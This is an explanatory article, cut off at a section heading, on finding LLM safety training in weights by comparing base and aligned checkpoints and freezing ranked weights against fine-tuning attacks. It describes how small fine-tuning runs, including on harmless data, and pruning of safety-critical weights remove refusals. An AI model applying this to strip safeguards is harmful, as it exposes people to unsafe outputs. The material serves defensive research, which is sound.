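# Finding a language model's safety training in its weights: ranking parameters by change from the base model and freezing them under attack

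## Aligned models, base models and fine-tuning attacks

A large language model is a program that continues text, using billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has little tendency to refuse requests. Further training on far less data produces an aligned model, the released chat model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Both models have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so anyone with both can subtract the base weights from the aligned weights, entry by entry, to get the weight change, ΔW. This change must contain whatever makes the aligned model refuse requests that the base model would not.

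Researchers look for safety training in a model's weights partly to understand how refusal works and partly to defend it. A short round of fine-tuning can remove an aligned model's refusals. If a small share of the weights were responsible for them, a developer could perhaps freeze that share and leave the rest trainable.

### Weights and layers

Weights are arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A matrix turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another, in which each number is a weighted sum of the inputs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each word or word fragment as a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier words. Its query and key matrices (q and k) determine how much each earlier word counts, its value matrix (v) determines what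 information is copied, and its output matrix (o) transforms the result before it is added to the vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step then processes each word's vector separately. Its gate and up matrices produce vectors with more numbers, and its down matrix brings the result back to the original size.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and an MLP that expands them to 14,336. Each of a layer's three MLP matrices therefore holds about 59 million weights. The query and output matrices hold about 17 million each, and the key and value matrices about 4 million each. The MLP has roughly four fifths of a layer's weights, so any comparison of attention weights with MLP weights is between a small set and a much larger one. The 32 layers together contain about 7 billion weights,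 so a finding that safety depends on only one per cent of them still refers to about 70 million weights.

### What the weight change contains

Alignment training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open Swiss models trained with supervised fine-tuning, further supervised fine-tuning on long documents, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and then DPO. A final stage trains the smaller model towards a published charter of values.

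ΔW includes changes from learning the chat format, tool use and better arithmetic as well as refusal, so a weight that moved a long way may have nothing to do with safety. Stage-by-stage releases help because researchers can measure the change over a single stage of training. Xu and colleagues published a checkpoint for each main stage, and *Olmo 3* (2025) came with every stage and checkpoint of its training.

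Another way to narrow ΔW is to start from a model that can already chat or reason and add only safety training. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) does this for one of its two model pairs. The aligned model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which had safety training on about 15,000 examples, and the "base" is the reasoning model it was trained from. That model is not strictly a base model, but subtracting its weights isolates the effect of safety training better than subtracting the pretrained model's weights would.

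### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. At each step, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error on the current examples, then moves it slightly that way. Freezing a weight means leaving it unchanged during these steps.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. It leaves each original matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

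W′ = W + γBA

According to the *LoRA Primer* from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, if W is n × n, then B is n × r and A is r × n, where r is the rank, a small number that the user picks. The scaling factor γ is constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA generally learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, when only the attention matrices had adapters, and in some runs when each training step used a large batch of examples.

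LoRA freezes every original weight in W, but the model computes with the sum W + γBA, which can differ from W in every entry. To protect weights, a freeze must therefore keep this sum fixed. The trainer can do this for a whole layer by attaching no adapter there, but protecting scattered individual weights requires an extra mask on the product BA.

### How little training it takes

A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes an aligned model's refusals, whether or not anyone intends it to. The crude version trains the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, put the number of training examples required at ten to a hundred.

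*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on ordinary, commonly used datasets also weakens refusals, though less than harmful data does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues took versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different amounts of safety training and fine-tuned them on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and had another model, GPT-4o mini, judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers it rated unsafe.

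| Starting model | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Plus 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Plus about 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Aligned with DPO | 0 | 66.96 | 67.88 | – | – |

The DPO row is the most striking. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples raised the model's share of unsafe answers from zero to two thirds, and using fifty times as many examples added less than one percentage point. More than half of the answers were still unsafe when Guo and colleagues deliberately picked the hundred Alpaca examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety, so the result did not depend on an unlucky draw of examples.

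They also argue that general ability suffers much less than refusal, but their full fine-tuning runs are weaker evidence for this than they suggest. The released chat model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model was badly damaged, and the loss of refusals was one part of the damage. The LoRA runs are better evidence because, after 5,000 examples, the same model still scored 65.3% on MMLU while giving unsafe answers to 44.8% of the harmful requests.

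Fine-tuning may stop a model's safety training from working without erasing it. Training on ten safety examples was enough to bring the share of unsafe answers back to zero after a 100-example fine-tuning run, and fifty were enough after a run of 5,000. In one case, starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the unsafe share from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the request as harmful, but that this no longer leads to a refusal. If they are right, an attack could remove the refusals without changing the weights used to recognise harmful requests.

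### Who controls the training

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights controls all further training of that copy, including the data, the method and which weights can change. The developer can ask them to freeze certain weights but can't make them do it. An attacker with the weights also doesn't need to disguise anything, so the harmful fine-tuning tests in *TamperBench* (2026) use only harmful data. An attacker trying to get past a provider would mix a little harmful data into harmless data.

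A customer of a fine-tuning service is in a much weaker position. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) set out the usual assumptions in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. The customer only uploads a dataset, which may include harmful examples. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, and can also filter the data. A defender can enforce a freeze only in this setting. Some customers intend harm, but Huang and colleagues think it is more common for customers to upload harmful data because they never checked it.

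Some services fall in between and give customers more control. On Thinking Machines' Tinker, customers write their own training loop and loss function, but the company runs each update on its own machines and offers only LoRA. Because it runs the updates, the company could in principle still freeze chosen weights.

The value of a freeze therefore depends on how many people train through services, and that is changing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and will accept no new jobs from anyone from 6 January 2027. Google still offers fine-tuning. Its tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose weights are not public. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* offers full fine-tuning or LoRA for models such as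 Llama 3.1, which anyone can also download and train themselves. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights of Inkling, Thinking Machines' own first model, were also available for download, and that customers could tune it on Tinker. A freeze on Tinker would protect against a careless customer, but a determined one could avoid it by downloading the weights.

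### Measuring attack success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests on which the attack worked. Some studies search each answer for stock refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a success. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines ASR as one minus the refusal rate. By that definition, a base model starts near 100% because it hardly ever refuses. Other studies, including the one by Guo and colleagues, use a judge model to rate the answers and count those rated unsafe.

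Refusal-phrase matching and safety classifiers can disagree. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both methods, using Meta's Llama-Guard as the safety classifier, and the results conflicted for 9,653 answers, about one in ten. In 92% of these conflicts, the answer contained no recognised refusal phrase, but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Such an answer might be a lecture on the law or a reply too vague to help a criminal. Phrase matching alone would have counted these nearly 8,900 answers as successful attacks.

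Broken models widen the gap. A model that produces gibberish does not refuse, so phrase-matching scores it as fully compromised even though its output is useless. This matters a good deal for experiments that delete weights. Garbled text can also be miscounted as a refusal if it happens to contain the right words. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues also require that the original model assign the text a reasonably high probability.

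### Three meanings of "stored"

Suppose a method picks out some weights as safety-critical. The claim that the model's safety is stored in them can mean that refusal needs them, that they are enough to produce refusal, or that protecting them protects refusal. Each meaning has its own experiment. Write S for the chosen weights and R for all the others:

| Claim | What happens to S | What R contains | Result that supports the claim |
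|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | removed (set to zero, or back to base values) | aligned weights | refusals disappear |
| Enough | transplanted from the aligned model | base weights | refusals appear |
| Protective | frozen at aligned values | whatever the attack leaves there | refusals survive |

A set of weights S can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient. For example, S might turn an internal signal for "harmful request" into the words of a refusal. Deleting S would end the refusals, but copying S into a base model would have no effect if the base model's other weights did not supply the signal in a form that S can use.

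The reverse happens when a model has more than one route to the same behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example involving truthfulness rather than refusal. An earlier method had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention step) as the source of truthful answers. Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit to those 16 heads, and it worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Doing the same with 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, as did editing a single head in five of the 24 cases they tried. This is less of a concern for transplants, which copy weights that alignment training has already produced instead of searching for new ones. Still, a successful transplant shows one place refusal can come from, and there may be others.

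Protection is a different claim because R is no longer fixed. The attack keeps changing R until the model complies, and it can override S without changing it. A set that passed the freezing test against every possible attack would also have to be enough, since R could end up at its base values. But no experiment can try every attack, so in practice a set may pass either test and fail the other. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already found a similar gap for factual knowledge, where the layer in which a standard tracing method locates a fact does not help in choosing which layer to edit to replace it.

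Freezing half of a model can also preserve its refusals simply because any training run then has fewer weights to change, whichever half is frozen. To rule this out, an experimenter needs to run a control that freezes an equal number of weights chosen without regard to safety, repeat the attack, and check whether the model refuses less often than it did with the original freeze.

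## How weights are scored by their change from the base model

Ranking weights by how far alignment training moved them assumes that each weight has much the same function in the base and aligned models. This is reasonable because alignment training starts from the base weights and changes them in small steps. The assumption would not hold for two models trained from separate random starting points, even with the same architecture and training data.

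### From two checkpoints to a mask

The researcher pairs up the matrices and checks that their shapes agree. Some chat models have extra vocabulary entries for the chat format, which the researcher leaves out because the base model has no counterpart for them. If the aligned model comes as a LoRA adapter, the researcher first adds the adapter's update, γBA, to the original matrix. The change in a matrix is ΔW = W − W₀, where W is the aligned version and W₀ is the base version. The simplest importance score for the weight in row i and column j is |ΔWᵢⱼ|, the size of its change regardless of sign. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) uses this score as a baseline called Weight-Diff. It compares an aligned model with a copy that has been through a fine-tuning attack, but the calculation is the same.

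Absolute change is a better guide to the effect on the model's computation than relative change, |ΔWᵢⱼ| divided by |W₀ᵢⱼ|. A weight multiplies its input, so changing it by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 times the input, whatever the weight's starting value. The relative change would be 0.5 for a weight that started at 0.02 but only 0.01 for a weight that started at 1. Relative change also becomes very large for weights that started near zero, so using it requires a small constant in the denominator.

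The next choice is which weights to rank against each other. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks all of a model's weights together. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) takes the top fraction of each layer, and *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes the top fraction of each matrix row. A global ranking can put most of the chosen weights in a few layers. This may mean that safety is concentrated in those layers, or it may only mean that scores are generally higher there. A per-layer ranking takes the same fraction of every layer by construction, so its result is not evidence that safety is spread evenly across layers.

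Global ranking is also difficult because the scores of a 70-billion-weight model may not fit in a graphics processor's memory. Qi and colleagues estimate a cut-off from a small sample of each layer's scores, such as 1%. They set the cut-off low enough to keep about one and a half times as many weights as they want, then sort only those.

A mask M marks the top fraction of weights. It is a table of the same shape as W, with a 1 for each chosen weight and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Subtracting M⊙ΔW from W returns the chosen weights to their base values, and adding M⊙ΔW to W₀ transplants them into the base model. Multiplying every training update by 1 − M, entry by entry, freezes the chosen weights.

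### A worked example

Suppose a model has only four weights. The table gives each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which a safety loss changes as the weight changes. The safety loss is higher when the aligned model assigns a lower probability to a refusal of a harmful request. Only the gradients' sizes matter here, so the table omits their signs.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
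|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Aligned value | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Size of change | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Relative change | 4% | 0% | 200% | 10% |
| Size of gradient | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change × gradient | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Aligned value × gradient | 2.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Weights 3 and 4 changed the most, by the same amount, so a mask that selects the top half by size of change is (0, 0, 1, 1). Weight 1 changed only a fifth as much, but the safety loss is 25 times as sensitive to weight 1 as to weight 3, and 50 times as sensitive as to weight 4. Multiplying each change by its gradient therefore gives weight 1 the highest score, five times that of weight 3, and the mask becomes (1, 0, 1, 0).

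### Where the product of change and gradient comes from

The product estimates how much the safety loss would change if a weight went back to its base value. For a small move, a smooth function changes by about its slope times the move, which is the first-order Taylor expansion. Write L for the safety loss and g for its gradient at the aligned weights. Going back to the base model means moving by −ΔW, so

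L(W₀) ≈ L(W) − Σ gᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ

If only one weight goes back, only its own term remains in the sum, and the size of that term is the score:

score = |gᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ|

Poppi and colleagues' Safety Information Localization (SIL) applies this formula to a fine-tuning attack. The score is the average of |(Wₐ − W) · g| over a set of calibration examples, where Wₐ is the attacked model's weights. The gradient is again taken at the aligned weights, but the loss is for harmful answers to harmful requests. SIL therefore ranks weights by how much their change during the attack affected how likely the model was to comply. A weight that the attack didn't change scores zero, even if alignment training changed it.

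The approximation is weakest where training has minimised the safety loss. Suppose the safety loss depends on weight 1 as 50(w − 0.52)². At the aligned value of 0.52 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, yet returning the weight to its base value of 0.50 raises the loss by 0.02. Alignment training pushes the average gradient towards zero in the same way. Poppi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues reduce the problem by taking the absolute value for each example before averaging, so gradients of +5 and −5 give 5 instead of cancelling to 0. This doesn't help when the slope is zero for every example. Each score is also calculated as if only that weight changed, although every experiment changes millions together.

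Poppi and colleagues also checked how specific their scores are to harmful content. They selected the top 20% of weights, so two unrelated selections would overlap by about 20%. After an English-language attack on Qwen-2, the weights selected using harmful English examples shared 90.5% with those selected using harmful Italian examples, 61.5% with those selected using harmful Arabic examples, and 36.2% with those selected using harmless instructions. For Llama-3.1, the overlap with the harmless selection was 49.5%. Some overlap is expected because new calibration data alters only the gradient, not the weight change. Even so, up to half of the "safety" weights would have been selected without any harmful examples.

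### Scores that need only the aligned model

Most published scores don't use a base model. They keep the gradient but replace ΔW with another guess at how far a weight might move.

SNIP, a score that was designed for shrinking networks, assumes that the weight goes all the way to zero. The move is then the weight itself, and the score is

SNIP = average of |Wᵢⱼ · gᵢⱼ|

Wei and colleagues compute it on harmful requests with refusals as the answers. Their data came from 420 requests in the AdvBench collection, which they gave to Llama-2-7B-chat, keeping the answers that declined. They made one version with the full answers and another with only the opening words, such as "I am sorry", because those words strongly influence what follows. (They call individual weights "neurons", a word that other researchers use for whole rows or columns.)

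The last row of the example gives the SNIP scores. Weight 2 ranks second, ahead of the two weights that moved furthest, even though alignment training did not move it. This is because SNIP estimates how much removing the whole weight would weaken refusal, including whatever the weight already did in the base model, while the change-based score covers only what alignment training added.

The difference matters because the base model may supply part of what refusal depends on. Lee and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the contrast they use to study refusal, and scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe scored 0.915 in the base model and 0.958 in the aligned one. At layer 12 of OLMo-2-13B, the scores were 0.931 and 0.961. Most of the information was present before alignment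 training, so the weights that compute it could be essential to refusal and still have a ΔW close to zero.

Some methods score each weight by the size of its gradient alone, |gᵢⱼ|, which amounts to assuming that every weight moves equally far. Kim, Won and colleagues first express the weights in different coordinates, then sum the gradient magnitudes over harmful requests paired with refusals.

Expected Safety Impact (ESI), from Qi and colleagues, differs in both factors:

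ESI = |σ(Wᵢⱼ) · ∂S/∂Wᵢⱼ|

Here S is the average safety rating that a judge model gives to the model's own answers to harmful requests, so the method needs no example refusals. The gradient of S can't be computed directly, because a model generates text by choosing one word fragment at a time, and these discrete choices are not differentiable. Qi and colleagues replace each choice with a smooth mixture of the possible fragments, match the fragments to those in the judge's vocabulary, and trace the judge's rating back through the mixture to the weights. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge and got similar results with a second judge.

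The other factor, σ, is a standard deviation used as a proxy for how far fine-tuning is likely to move the weight. A single number has no standard deviation, so σ must describe a group of weights, but the formula doesn't specify which group. If the group is the whole matrix, every weight in it has the same σ, so ESI ranks the weights within that matrix in the same order as the gradient alone, and σ affects only comparisons between matrices. Qi and colleagues found that adding noise to the top-ranked weights damaged refusals more under ESI's ranking than under SNIP's or Wanda's, but their test doesn't separate the effect of σ from that of the judge-based gradient.

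Wanda, another score from work on shrinking networks, uses no gradient at all:

Wanda = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Xⱼ lists the values that arrive at input j over all the calibration text, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the weight becomes zero, output i changes by Wᵢⱼ times the input at each position in the text, and the total size of these changes, calculated the same way, is exactly the Wanda score. Wei and colleagues count only positions in the model's answer, not in the request. Wanda takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the data. But it measures the effect on the matrix's immediate output, and a weight can change that output a great deal without affecting whether the model refuses.

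A related method, which Qi and colleagues describe as one of their baselines, scores whole rows or columns of weights. It switches off a row or column, measures how much the model's internal activations change on a harmful request, and keeps the rows and columns that matter consistently across many such requests.

### Removing weights that general ability also needs

A weight can have a high safety score without being specific to safety. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to parse the sentence, recognize fraud and write a grammatical reply, and the weights for all of this will score highly on refusal data. Deleting the highest-scoring weights stops the refusals, but Wei and colleagues found that it also badly damages the model's general ability.

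Their remedy is to score every weight twice, once on the safety data and once on a utility dataset of ordinary instructions and answers from which they had filtered anything related to safety. They then subtract one set from the other:

S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

Sˢ(q) contains the top q% of weights in each row by safety score, and Sᵘ(p) contains the top p% by utility score. The final set contains every weight in Sˢ(q) that is not in Sᵘ(p). With p and q both at 5, a weight in the top 5% for safety stays if it is outside the top 5% for utility. If the two rankings were unrelated, 4.75% of the weights would remain. The more the rankings agree, the fewer weights remain.

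The subtraction is crude because it considers only whether each score passes a cutoff, not by how much. A weight with the highest safety score in its row is excluded from the safety-critical set if its utility score just makes the top 5%, while one that barely qualifies on safety is kept if its utility score just misses. The result also depends heavily on p and q. Wei and colleagues searched over values from 0.1 to 90 for combinations that removed refusals while preserving general ability, so their figure of about 3% for the share of safety-critical weights reflects the search as well as the model. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) still uses the same subtraction, combined with Wanda scores.

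The scores differ considerably in what a researcher must have to compute them:

| Score | Checkpoints | Data | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | base and aligned | none | no |
| Change × gradient | base and aligned | harmful requests with refusals | yes |
| SIL | aligned and attacked | harmful requests with harmful answers | yes |
| SNIP | aligned | harmful requests with refusals | yes |
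| Gradient alone | aligned | harmful requests with refusals | yes |
| Wanda | aligned | harmful requests with refusals | no |
| ESI | aligned | harmful requests and a judge model | yes, through the judge |
| Set difference | same as the score it uses | also ordinary instructions with answers | same as the score it uses |

Size of change is the only one that needs no data, which is its main attraction.

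### Choosing the reference checkpoint

The base model is often the wrong checkpoint to subtract. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how many stored weights stayed the same between successive public checkpoints. Only 0.6% stayed the same between Qwen3-8B-Base and Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, which had supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Between Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT and the final Klear-Reasoner-8B, which added reinforcement learning, 69.5% stayed the same. Subtracting the base model from the final model would show that nearly every weight had changed, but not which roughly 30% changed during reinforcement learning.

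Neither stage was safety training, but the arithmetic is the same. A checkpoint from just before safety training, like the reasoning model that Zong and colleagues used, is a better reference than the base model because subtracting it removes the changes from earlier stages exactly. Such a checkpoint isn't always available, since many developers publish only the first and last ones. If refusal examples were mixed in with ordinary instructions, no such checkpoint exists.

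Even with a perfect reference, ranking weights by their change is hard to interpret because some weights move easily whatever the training is for. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had made from the same starting model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they measured what share of the weights changed in either model had changed in both. In one middle layer, the share was 58% for the query matrix, against 43% expected by chance, and 55% for the output matrix, against 37%. The overlap is clearly above chance. Zhu and colleagues describe the location of the changes as largely independent of the data, but that seems too strong because, given these figures, the data could still have a substantial effect.

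A weight can rank highly just because it moves easily when the starting model is fine-tuned. One check would be to fine-tune the same reference checkpoint on something unrelated to safety and rank the weights by that change too. If a weight is near the top of both rankings, its high rank is no particular reason to think it is involved in refusal.

### Rounding

Developers usually publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.00012 near 0.02 to about 0.0039 near 0.75. A change registers if it moves the weight more than half a gap from its stored value. An update of 0.0001 to a weight of 0.02 is therefore recorded, as a change of about 0.00012, but the same update to a weight of 0.75 is rounded away.

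Small updates can still add up during training, because the training program normally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it each time the model runs. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights did not change. A typical step at the paper's settings moves a weight by around 0.000003, so a weight of 0.02 needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes, and a weight of 0.75 needs about 650.

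*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 30-billion-weight model under five kinds of reinforcement learning. In two of them, each update changed fewer than 1% of the stored weights but a far larger share of the weights in the 32-bit copy.

A released bfloat16 model computes with its stored values, so a change erased by rounding has no effect on its behaviour, and a researcher who deletes or transplants weights can ignore it. But ΔW can mislead as a record of training. If 70% of weights are unchanged, training may still have applied updates to all of them, with the updates surviving rounding mainly in the small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed small weights more often than chance would predict. When they raised the learning rate, which made each step larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

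The method of counting unchanged weights can add further errors. A common shortcut treats any difference below a fixed tolerance, such as 0.00001, as zero. But bfloat16 values near 0.0001 are only about 0.0000005 apart, so a weight of that size could move twenty steps and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues use a tolerance of one thousandth of the weight's size, which is always smaller than the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values and so catches every change in a stored value. Comparing checkpoints in different formats can instead count unchanged weights as changed. If the base checkpoint is in float16, which has finer spacing, and the aligned one is in bfloat16, rounding alone makes most of their weights differ.

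### Rescaling

Different sets of weights can also make exactly the same model. The attention step compares two words by multiplying one word's vector x by the query matrix Q and the other's vector y by the key matrix K, and then taking the dot product of the results. For any positive number c,

(cQx) · (c⁻¹Ky) = (Qx) · (Ky)

so multiplying Q by c and dividing K by c leaves every output as it was. If both checkpoints are rescaled in this way, the weight changes become

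ΔQ → cΔQ and ΔK → c⁻¹ΔK

Suppose alignment training changed a query weight by 0.02 and a key weight by 0.03, so that the key weight ranks higher. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights in both the base model and the aligned model makes these changes 0.04 and 0.015. The query weight then ranks higher, even though both models behave exactly as before.

Rescaling only the aligned checkpoint is worse. The measured change is then cQ − Q₀, which equals cΔQ + (c − 1)Q₀. With c = 1.05, every query weight that alignment training did not change appears to have changed by 5%.

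*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the pairs of matrices that allow this exchange: query and key, value and output, and the up and down matrices in a gated MLP. Gradients scale inversely to weights, so multiplying Q by c divides its gradient by c. SNIP scores don't change, because c cancels when the weight is multiplied by the gradient. Change times gradient also stays the same if both checkpoints are rescaled equally, but if only the aligned one is rescaled, the product gains a term of (1 − 1/c) times the base weight times the original gradient. Rescaling can change Wanda scores, but it multiplies all the scores in a row by the same factor, so the ranking within each row stays the same.

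The gradient alone has no such protection. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that choosing a suitable c for each attention head can put the heads in any order by gradient size without changing the model's outputs. In one test, two rescaled versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but four of the 22 heads selected for removal by gradient ranking differed between them. After the removal, one version was right 95% of the time and the other 51%, about the same as guessing.

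That was the most extreme of 14 such tests, and the rescaling was deliberate. The eight public checkpoints Kim examined were already mildly out of balance, with factors of 0.84 to 1.08 needed to even out their pairs. An imbalance of that size would mostly change the order of weights with similar scores. Compression tools pose a greater risk because some routinely rescale paired matrices, so a compressed checkpoint is a poor choice for either model in the subtraction.

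The remedy that Kim proposes for training also works for comparing checkpoints. It rescales the two matrices in a pair until they have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If the sizes are 8 and 2, dividing the larger matrix by 2 and doubling the smaller one makes both 4. Every rescaled version of a pair has the same balanced version, so balancing both checkpoints before subtracting removes the problem when each pair was rescaled by a single factor. Attention heads that were rescaled separately need to be balanced one by one.

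Besides being rescaled, the numbers that a head's value matrix produces can be mixed together in any reversible way, as long as the output matrix undoes the mixing. The head then does the same thing with entirely different weights. Zhu and colleagues made changes of this sort to two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training it. In those two layers, the positions of the weights that training changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high.

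Kim, Won and colleagues go further and conclude that single entries of a matrix are the wrong units for locating safety. A behaviour may depend on a particular combination of many weights, none of which stands out alone. They run refusal examples through the model, find the directions along which each layer's inputs vary most, and rewrite the weight matrix in terms of those directions. They then rank and freeze the new coordinates, each a combination of the original weights.

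## What comparisons of base and aligned weights show

If alignment training changed only a few weights, a search for safety training would have few weights to cover. Several groups have counted the weights that change, and the number depends heavily on the stage of training.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left 68.5–96% unchanged. In Tulu 3, an open family of models, the DPO stage left 81.4% unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

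DPO still changed about 1.5 billion weights in the smaller Tulu model and 3.4 billion in the larger. Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, but the normalisation weights, which rescale vectors between steps, hardly changed.

How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only 7–8% unchanged. They attribute this to a model needing little correction on text to which it already assigns high probability. Miahi and Belilovsky emphasize the learning rate more. In their runs, reinforcement learning became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, so its weight updates have to be small, and rounding hides most of them.

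Zhu and colleagues repeated the count on newer checkpoints, mostly for mathematics and code, using a tolerance suited to bfloat16. They found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The stages therefore do differ, but largely in how far they move the weights. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured this in OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size, while DPO and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%.

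The number of weights a researcher has to consider when looking for refusal depends largely on which training stage included the refusal examples. If it was the supervised stage, nearly every weight is a candidate.

### Singular value decomposition

A change can touch nearly every weight and still follow only a few patterns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds these patterns by writing the matrix as a sum:

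ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each u has one number for every row of the matrix, and each v has one for every column. Both have length 1, so the singular value s gives the term's strength, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. Each term is a direction of change that adds the pattern u to the matrix's output in proportion to how much of the pattern v is in the input. The rank of ΔW is the number of terms with non-zero strength.

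Within one term, the entry in row i and column j is s·uᵢ·vⱼ, which is zero only if one of these factors is zero. Suppose u is proportional to (1, 3) and v to (1, 2). The change might then be

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Row 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

All four weights change, but the second row is three times the first, so the rank is 1. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, about 8,200 numbers specify a rank-1 change, which can alter all 16.8 million weights. Conversely, a change confined to the diagonal alters at most 4,096 weights but can have full rank. The changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured could therefore leave most weights unchanged and still have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

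Real weight changes almost never have exactly low rank, so it is more useful to measure how much of the change is in the strongest directions. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in ΔW, so each direction accounts for a share of the total. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and compared the change with random noise in matrices of the same shape. On average, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared change, compared with 0.6% for noise. But 97.3% of the directions were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest one, compared with 99.6% for noise.

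The change thus has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so "concentrated" and "nearly full rank" are both accurate descriptions of it.

### Safety in the strongest directions

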